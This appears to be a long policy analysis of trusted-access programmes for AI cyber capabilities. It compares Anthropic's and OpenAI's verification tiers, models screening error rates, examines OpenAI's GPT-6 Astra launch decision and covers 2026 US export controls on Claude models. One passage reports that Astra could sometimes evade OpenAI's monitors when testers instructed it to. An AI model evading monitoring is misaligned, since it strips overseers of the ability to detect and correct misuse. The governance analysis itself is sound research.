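Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes an initial group of twelve partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new members included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

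Anthropic said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet security requirements before getting access.

The size of a possible attack indicates how much protection a partner could provide, but not whether its staff are trustworthy. The security requirements partly address this by making it harder for an intruder to take over the partner's access. Selecting software makers as partners also largely settles authorisation, because a company doesn't need anyone else's permission to scan its own code.

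But outsiders can't check the selection. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave no details of who had joined in June, although sources named Netskope and Rubrik as two of the new members. An organisation that Anthropic left out can't tell whether it was too small, too insecure or overlooked.

Invitation-only access also can't reach many people. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if only 100,000 did, Glasswing's 200 members would be 0.2% of them.

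### Selection by application

In April, OpenAI invited defenders to apply and offered more powerful capabilities at higher levels of verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower release. OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

Publishing criteria, rather than inviting users, lets applicants see what they lack and obtain it. It also gives them a basis for contesting a rejection. The disadvantage is that a malicious applicant can also see which documents to obtain.

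OpenAI judges applicants on identity, risk, intended use and their ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion is close to the test Anthropic used for Glasswing, and it favours applicants whose work already protects many people. Anthropic has partly merged its two access routes, Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program. In October, it said that existing Glasswing members would move into the program's highest tier and would not need fresh approval for current models.

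### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had these rules in place for the Cyber Verification Program at the beginning of December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
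| Applicants | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business verification, description of the work | The same, plus proof that depends on the type of applicant | Authority to test critical systems, list of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication, frequent replacement of access keys | Phishing-resistant authentication, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
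| User limit | None by default for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password to sign in. Some methods, such as a hardware key, are phishing-resistant, meaning they also protect against fake login pages. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant methods for Defense Access too and will stop accepting long-lived access keys in that tier.

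For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on who is applying:

- **In-house red teams**, whose members attack their own organisation's systems to test them, need proof of a security programme. A current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will do, as will a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team names its leader and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also shows its skill through certificates, published work or a redacted test report.
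- **Testing firms** need one credential in the firm's own name. It can be a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws.
- **Smaller testing firms without such a credential** need a business registration at least one year old, public information about their services and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. They also supply a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
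- **Government red teams** provide the same details of leadership, authorisation and skill as in-house teams, but don't need the separate proof of a security programme.

Most of this evidence concerns identity and competence. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that they get permission for each test, but its list for testing firms doesn't include this, even though they usually work on other people's systems. A contract from a smaller firm shows that one past client gave permission. Apart from the description of planned work and the background checks, very little of the evidence bears on intent, and the organisation runs those checks itself and attests to Anthropic that it has done so.

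The customer's administrator chooses the users, but in the two higher tiers they must belong to the team named in the application. Anthropic enforces the user limits through technical controls on its developer console. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose relaxed access until the number of users is back within the limit. The limits restrict how many people could misuse an approval, but Anthropic still relies on the administrator to choose suitable users.

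An applicant for Specialized Access, even one that runs a power grid, has to show that its work involves high-risk offensive testing of such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. The joint review with the US government takes longer than a review for Red Team Access.

An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of the application. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The target response time was two business days for a single level of access in July and seven business days for all three tiers in October. By December, each tier had its own target.

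### Work for clients

Approval for any tier covers only internal use (security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure) and independent bug bounty research. A testing firm that wants to use its access for customers needs a separate approval for each service, and Anthropic aims to decide within about a week.

Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements. In a managed service, a firm's staff use Claude and review everything before the customer receives it. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic began accepting applications for constrained products after October, but only for Defense Access. In the third arrangement, customers prompt the model themselves, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products of this kind.

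The firm has to explain who operates the model and what customers receive, and a company officer has to sign off. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

These rules reflect the view Anthropic set out in August that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. A customer who receives only a finished patch has much less opportunity to do that, so Anthropic doesn't have to vet every customer. But a report can still be dangerous if it describes an unrepaired flaw in a system the customer doesn't own, so the firm has to establish who owns the system before it starts the work.

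### OpenAI's tiers

What OpenAI's two Daybreak tiers unlock depends on the model. At the end of November, the rules for the main models were:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for some organisations | Reduced refusals |
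| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with a further approval |

The exception applies to people whose organisation holds Daybreak Red approval. They can get reduced refusals from GPT-6 Astra with only a Blue setting on their own account, while an independent researcher with Blue approval gets the standard safeguards on the same model. The exception was new. Around 20 November, OpenAI still limited reduced refusals on Astra to Red customers and said it was working on extending them.

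Blue covers work such as checking vulnerabilities, analysing malware and responding to incidents, and OpenAI recommends that most security teams start there. Red covers authorised penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research. The division resembles the one between Anthropic's Defense and Red Team tiers, but OpenAI also requires more trust for a more capable model. An applicant who qualified for relaxed access to GPT-6 Sol does not automatically qualify for GPT-6.2 Astra.

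Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Willison wrote in April that the identity check uses a photograph of a government document, which a company called Persona processes. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security capabilities, the work they plan to do and the account they will use. It publishes less detail about acceptable proof than Anthropic does for Red Team Access, so it is harder for an organisation to predict whether it will qualify.

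A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval. In April, government applicants had to go through the same vetting as businesses, according to a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

OpenAI forbids approved users from sharing their access with customers. Security companies that want to serve clients apply to a separate partner programme, where they keep control of the model and agree the limits of each job with the client.

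### What screening can achieve

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a trusted-access programme and 20 of them are malicious. The developer's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones:

| | Applicants | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Honest | 9,980 | 9,481 | 499 |

The check reduces the malicious share from one in 500 applicants to about one in 4,700 approved users. As with blocked requests, most of the errors fall on honest people. They make up about 97% of those rejected, so a rejection is poor evidence that somebody is dangerous. All the figures are invented, and no developer knows how many of its own applicants are malicious.

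Suppose a stricter check stops 95% of malicious applicants but rejects 10% of honest ones. It admits one malicious applicant instead of two and rejects 998 honest ones instead of 499. If each honest user would have prevented 1 unit of harm a year, the stricter check is worthwhile only if the additional malicious user it keeps out would have caused more than 499 units a year.

The two malicious applicants who pass the original check are unlikely to be typical of the 20. The check catches careless applicants, so those who pass may have real skills, companies that look legitimate or a job at a respected firm. On average, they could each do much more harm than one of the 18 the developer stopped.

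Letting rejected applicants reapply admits more honest people but also more malicious ones. If everyone rejected tries once more and the second result is independent of the first, the number of honest people shut out falls from 499 to about 25, and the number of malicious people admitted rises from 2 to about 4. In practice the results would not be independent, because an honest researcher rejected for lacking a certificate will probably still lack it a week later, while a malicious applicant may have learned which document to forge.

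A developer would also struggle to measure how often its check is right. It never sees what rejected applicants would have done, and it learns that an approved user is malicious only after detecting misuse. It could pay testers to apply with false documents, but that would measure how well the check catches impostors, not dishonest professionals.

### Why identity checks do not reveal intent

A know-your-customer check can establish that a passport is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. Better document scanning would not expose a penetration tester at an accredited firm who plans to blackmail a client, because the tester's passport, certificates and employer are all real.

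Suppose 12 of the 20 malicious applicants use false identities or sham companies and the other 8 apply as themselves. A perfect identity check stops the 12, which is 60%. To reach the 90% in the example, the developer has to stop 6 of the remaining 8 by some other means.

Identity checks are still useful for other reasons. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) notes that they could let a developer trace misuse to a user. The risk of being traced may deter someone with a career to lose, but it will have less effect on someone the police can't reach. Verified identities also make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and security keys make it harder for an intruder to take over an approved account.

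*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes ways to better judge an applicant's intent. A developer could ask for government identification, search terrorist lists and news reports, and examine the applicant's past requests to the model. The proposal draws partly on the practices of banks, which look more closely at higher-risk customers and may ask who ultimately owns a company, which helps to expose sham businesses.

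The other review covers how the applicant plans to use the model. The developer first writes a policy on which uses justify access to dual-use capabilities, based on the threats and expected benefits. Each applicant then submits a statement of intended use, much as academics submit plans for dual-use research to an institutional review body. After approval, the developer checks whether the user's requests match the statement.

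A statement of intended use gives the developer something to compare with the user's later conduct. This works best when the declared use is narrow. If a laboratory declares a gene-therapy project and then asks how to evade the checks on DNA orders, the mismatch is obvious. A dishonest penetration tester is much harder to catch this way, because an honest one would make many of the same requests, but with the agreement of the target's owner. For offensive security work, proof of that agreement is therefore more informative than a general statement about improving security.

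A user's past requests are also ambiguous evidence. A security researcher's history may contain many blocked questions about exploits because the researcher needs the programme. New customers have no history to review, and a patient attacker can make harmless requests until their history looks clean.

Shah and colleagues also described a way to avoid vetting most customers. The developer could make the model broadly available and check a user's permission only when a request involves a dual-use capability. This depends on a classifier that recognises those requests, and it doesn't make the vetting better at detecting intent.

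### Who finds it hard to qualify

Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers. Anthropic limits independent researchers to Defense Access, which does not cover exploit development. OpenAI says some individuals have Daybreak Red as an exception, but others can't apply for it. The security argument for this is reasonable, because an organisation can control its staff's devices, check their backgrounds and notice unusual behaviour. However, that argument is only about supervision, and an independent researcher may be more skilled than anyone on an approved team.

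Small firms can qualify for Red Team Access, but a one-person consultancy with none of the listed credentials can't use the alternative route, which requires two certified testers. A new firm has to wait until its registration is a year old. The easiest way to meet the evidence requirement may be to find and report a flaw, since a single recent CVE credit in the firm's name is enough.

An overall error rate can hide these differences. In the screening example, suppose that 1,000 of the honest applicants are independents or small firms and the check wrongly rejects 30% of them. The check could reject about 2% of the other 8,980 and still have an overall error rate of 5%. A developer would need to compare rejection rates between groups to find out whether its rules were fair.

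In its July guidance, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic acknowledged that it would occasionally reject eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form. The December guidance advises rejected applicants to reapply, ideally with stronger evidence. Reapplying helps applicants who forgot a document more than those whose circumstances don't fit the rules.

Applicants outside the United States face questions that have little to do with their conduct. In October, Anthropic said it considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, because even an honest company may be unable to refuse its government. But Anthropic did not list the countries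 that concern it, so a foreign firm can't judge its chances in advance. Anthropic points to Glasswing's international members and says it is working with the US government to make more organisations abroad eligible.

Early access can also strengthen companies that are already powerful. ABI Research, a market research firm, accepts that starting with the companies whose flaws could do the most damage is practical, but argues that it entrenches their advantage over competitors. Schneier (2026) says in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that restricting the model while vendors fix their software resembles the responsible disclosure that security researchers have long wanted. Both can be right, because making a major operating system safer benefits hundreds of millions of people and also gives its maker an advantage over a smaller rival that has to wait.

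The commercial advantage is more direct for companies that sell security services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC. Approval can also serve as advertising. Mondoo, a security vendor, presents its acceptance into Anthropic's programme as useful to anyone comparing suppliers. A competitor that Anthropic wrongly rejects may lose customers as well as access.

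Both developers reply that they are trying to reach many more defenders. OpenAI says its partners bring the models to organisations that could not run their own specialised programmes. Anthropic offers finished results through Claude Security and its partners' tools, and has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. These measures can protect a hospital or water company that would never qualify for direct access, but they do less for a small security firm competing with an approved partner for the hospital's business.

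## The developer as decision-maker

The developer first decides whether to offer a relaxed variant, then whether to approve each customer for it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out rules for launching models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework is the most useful to follow in detail because in September 2026 OpenAI applied it to GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

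### Who approves a launch at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision to deploy a model and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or designee appoints the group's members and chair, and can also decide without the group, which therefore can't block a launch by itself. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

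The group works from two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the results of the model's capability tests. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel Anthropic's policy. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards or different conditions.

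To pass, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI commits itself to little because it doesn't specify a required level of assurance for safeguards.

The objection matters most for trusted access. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a model is safe from malicious users: they can't get dangerous help from it, monitoring will stop them in time, or the people with access won't misuse it. For the first two, the framework suggests several tests, such as attempted jailbreaks and the time OpenAI takes to fix a known one. For the third, it suggests only widening access gradually and watching for abuse. Those steps can reveal a bad approval afterwards, but they give an approver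 little evidence for choosing the first users.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But if an approved user extorted money from one hospital, the harm would probably fall below both thresholds. In the framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could undermine that judgement. Neither framework contains a procedure for approving individual customers.

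### Whether a relaxed variant needs its own assessment

The Preparedness Framework has no separate rule for relaxed variants. It requires OpenAI to make a new assessment when a new or changed deployment could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability and the existing Safeguards Report doesn't cover the risks. One of OpenAI's examples is a significant change in deployment conditions that means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

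A fine-tuned copy with greater capabilities, such as GPT-6 Cyber, needs a new assessment, and OpenAI does assess its copies separately. It is less clear whether an account exemption needs one. The model is the same, and OpenAI tests capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, so the Capabilities Report should already cover what an approved user can get. But the Safeguards Report may rely on the refusals and classifiers that the exemption loosens, so OpenAI would need a different argument for approved users, based on vetting and monitoring.

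Once that argument covers an access tier, approving one more customer doesn't obviously change the deployment conditions. A tier could grow from 10 customers to 10,000 without another advisory group review, unless someone decided that the growth was a significant change. The total risk would rise with every approval, even if each customer were as trustworthy as the last. OpenAI could close this gap by setting a maximum number of users in the Safeguards Report and requiring a new review above it.

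### How OpenAI decided on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. By the time it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Some training and testing of Astra continued, but many of the model's workloads were still waiting for stronger security.

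On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The main evidence of capability was that Astra built a working attack on a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. As evidence for the safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account monitoring would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. All of these results come from OpenAI itself.

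OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, and that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company accepted the remaining risk, noting that in its tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The general version of Astra refused advanced security requests, but a small group of testers could use the model for such work. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, but by the end of November only people whose organisation held Red approval had received it. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work.

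OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September leave out the parts of the decision that an outsider would need in order to judge it:

- They don't name the person who approved the release or give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Two OpenAI researchers explained the release to reporters, but that doesn't mean either of them approved it.
- They don't give the number of testers or explain how OpenAI chose them.
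- They contain one finding that the safeguards were sufficient, with no separate finding for the testers. The 91.5% refusal rate can't support the testers' access, because the point of their access was that the model would refuse them less.

It is also unclear which rules applied. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and committed to halting development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The revision was still under way on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and no new version appears to have been public when Astra launched. OpenAI could argue that the controls it introduced in August were the missing standard. If so, it wrote the standard while developing the model and then decided for itself that the model met it.

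According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that prepared the evidence in July, while OpenAI says the team remains. In November, OpenAI's blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage of development and deployment, but said only that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group is responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. The blog post doesn't replace the framework, but its looser wording makes it unclear whether the group's review is still required.

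### The case for developer control

The developer knows its model better than anyone else. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. An outside official with only the public score might have missed the problem. But others may know more about an applicant. A government may know that a company is a front for a foreign intelligence service, and a hospital regulator may know which suppliers are reliable. A developer can also share its test results with another decision-maker, so its technical knowledge is a reason to consult it but doesn't prove that it should decide alone.

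A second advantage is speed, provided the developer employs enough reviewers. OpenAI went from its first public warning about Astra to a release in 27 days. Anthropic's reviews take longest in the tier it handles jointly with the US government, but the government may not be the cause, because those applications are also the most difficult and Anthropic's own Red Team reviews are running late too.

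The developer can also withdraw access to a hosted model at once. This is an advantage over a physical product, which an authority would have to find and seize. But the developer has to notice the misuse first, and closing an account doesn't recover an exploit the customer has already copied. The party that can switch off access also doesn't have to be the one that decides who gets it. A public body could make that decision and order the developer to carry it out, much as a court can order a bank to freeze an account.

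The case for developer control is strongest in emergencies, when somebody has to stop a customer within minutes. It is weaker for approvals, where a delay of a few days usually does less damage than a serious mistake.

### Selling what you approve

The developer can earn revenue from each approval, while other people bear most of the harm if the model is misused. Suppose that approving a large customer would bring the developer $200,000 a year in profit and give the customer another $100,000 in protection. If there is a 0.1% chance of a misuse that does $500 million of harm, the expected harm is $500,000, which exceeds the total benefit of $300,000. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its expected cost is $50,000, which leaves it with an expected gain of $150,000 from approving.

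The same incentive can make a developer too strict with small customers. A volunteer project might bring in $1,000 and prevent $2 million of harm to other people. At the same risk of misuse, approving it would bring society a net benefit of about $1.5 million but cost the developer $49,000. A company that followed its financial interest would approve too many large customers and too few volunteers. These figures are invented, and real companies also care about their reputation and stated mission.

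There is evidence that OpenAI sometimes accepts commercial losses for safety. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But in a lawsuit described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on that allegation. The evidence on both sides concerns training and launches, so it shows little about what happens when a valuable customer submits a weak application.

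Developers can also compete with the companies they vet. Anthropic sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, and decides whether security companies may offer rival products built on Claude. Anthropic has a good safety reason to check outside products, because it doesn't control how they work. But it also gains if a rival's approval is delayed or denied, and an applicant has no way to tell whether safety or competition decided the case.

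### Rules the developer can rewrite

OpenAI's advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a designee decides on them. One clause lets the company reduce its required safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI must first conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are useful limits, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

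Senior staff can propose changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to two boards for oversight and publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. The public can therefore learn of a change after OpenAI has relied on it.

Requiring the company to publish each change to its framework before using it to approve anything would be better than banning changes, since the 2025 framework had no finished safeguard standard for a model like Astra. In an emergency, the company could tighten its safeguards immediately and explain afterwards, but it would have to give notice before loosening them.

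### Whether criteria remove discretion

OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its alternative was to use objective criteria and automated checks. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios.

Automation removes some discretion. If software checks passports, a reviewer who dislikes an applicant can't reject a valid one, and everyone faces the same test. But somebody at OpenAI still chooses which documents count, how certain the software must be and what each tier unlocks. These are also central decisions about who can defend themselves, and a mistake in one rule affects every applicant it covers. However, outsiders can read and criticise a published rule, which they can't do with thousands of private judgements.

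Developers also keep much of their discretion over individual applications. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, it left decisions about access for US government agencies to its internal governance and safety reviews. Anthropic warns Red Team applicants that matching one of its published descriptions doesn't guarantee approval. A company could measure this discretion by having two reviewers assess the same applications separately, and then publish how often they disagree.

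Developers can also use their discretion to tighten a user's safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk. Its launch posts don't explain how an account gets that label or how the user could contest it.

Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access to its security programme at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The clause requires a violation, but Anthropic alone decides whether there has been one. If it mistakes an honest company's response to an attack for an attack, the company could lose access when it most needs help. Anthropic could keep its power to act immediately and still promise a prompt review afterwards by someone who did not make the decision.

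### What a fair procedure would contain

OpenAI's frameworks document parts of a fair procedure for launch decisions, while Anthropic's guidance for applicants documents parts of one for decisions about individual customers.

| Element | OpenAI's frameworks, for launches | Anthropic's guidance, for applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Internal record of the advisory group's decision and reasoning | Decision by email, with no promise of reasons |
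| Second reviewer | Advisory group, then chief executive or designee | US government, for Specialized Access only |
| Separation from sales | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Appeal | Board can reverse a decision | Reapplication after seven days |
| Expiry date | Six-monthly check on whether the risk report needs updating | None given |

**Written reasons** should state what the company unlocked and for whom, the evidence it relied on, the remaining risk, and who approved the decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A much shorter document could serve the same purpose for each tier or high-risk customer. A rejected applicant needs less detail, and the company could withhold anything that would help an impostor, but "we could not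 confirm your authority to test this system" is more useful than a bare refusal.

For accountability, Anthropic requires security firms that serve clients to name the officer who signs off on the service. But the guidance does not name anyone at Anthropic who signs off on the approval.

Requiring **a second reviewer** to approve each applicant reduces bad approvals but increases wrongful rejections. In the earlier screening example, adding an independent reviewer with the same error rates would cut the average number of malicious applicants admitted from 2 to 0.2, but raise the number of honest applicants rejected from 499 to about 973. A company could require two approvals only for its most dangerous tiers and use second reviewers elsewhere to check rejections.

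**Separation from sales** means that reviewers don't earn commission, don't report to anyone who does, and can't see how much an applicant spends. It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer maintains this separation. For example, Anthropic tells customers on Amazon's Bedrock service to ask their account team about the data retention exemption they currently need to join the programme. The account team might just pass the request on, but Anthropic doesn't say who decides. Developers also need to keep competitors' applications away from staff who work on the competing product.

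An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. Under Anthropic's current guidance, the only remedy is to reapply, which is no substitute for an appeal because the same reviewer could apply the same mistaken rule again. OpenAI employees can report suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework. This lets them challenge a launch but doesn't help a rejected customer.

**An expiry date** makes the developer check whether its reasons for granting access still hold. Testers change jobs, contracts end, and criminals can buy legitimate companies. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers who use access keys to replace them at least every seven days, but its guidance gives no expiry date for the approval itself. Its tiers also cover models "starting with" certain versions, so an approval can carry over to a more capable model than Anthropic had in mind when granting it.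 Annual renewal would address changes at the customer, but Anthropic would also need to review approvals whenever it released a much more capable model.

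## The government as gatekeeper

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to take over the decision about who could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing of AI models. The controls lasted 18 days. They are the clearest case so far of a public authority deciding who gets access to both a relaxed variant and its general-release counterpart.

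### The voluntary plan of 2 June

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

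Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether its model qualified. The developer could also give officials up to 30 days' access to test the model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with them to choose those partners. The order also directed federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

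BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, says a May draft allowed the government 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed that draft in late May.

The order sets no penalty for developers that stay out. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that these developers could find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form".

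The disclaimer about licensing was also narrower than it looked. It applies only to the order's section on frontier models, nothing in which authorises a mandatory licence. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

### From suspension to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says the letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

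The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic suspended both for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether they should have controls on users' nationality.

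On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged all models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. Five days later Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). More than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, regained access. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Organisations not on the list still needed a licence, and Lutnick didn't mention Fable 5.

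The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day, but it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who received the relaxed variant after the legal requirement ended.

### How one letter controlled two models

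The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter can ordinarily check whether an item is on the public list of controlled items.

The bureau can use an "is informed" letter to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

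The letter to Anthropic went much further. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a section of the 2018 act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but says there is no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

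The restrictions also covered foreigners inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to a visiting colleague from France, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, but it does apply to many researchers on temporary visas.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. An Anthropic researcher who works directly with a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense. A customer, by contrast, sends a request and gets an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers.

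The strongest argument against the directive comes from the bureau's own past decisions. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that the bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

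In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Critics of the directive argue that Congress would not need the bill if the department already had this power. This argument is weaker because a bill that only one chamber has passed can't settle what an earlier law means, and legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt.

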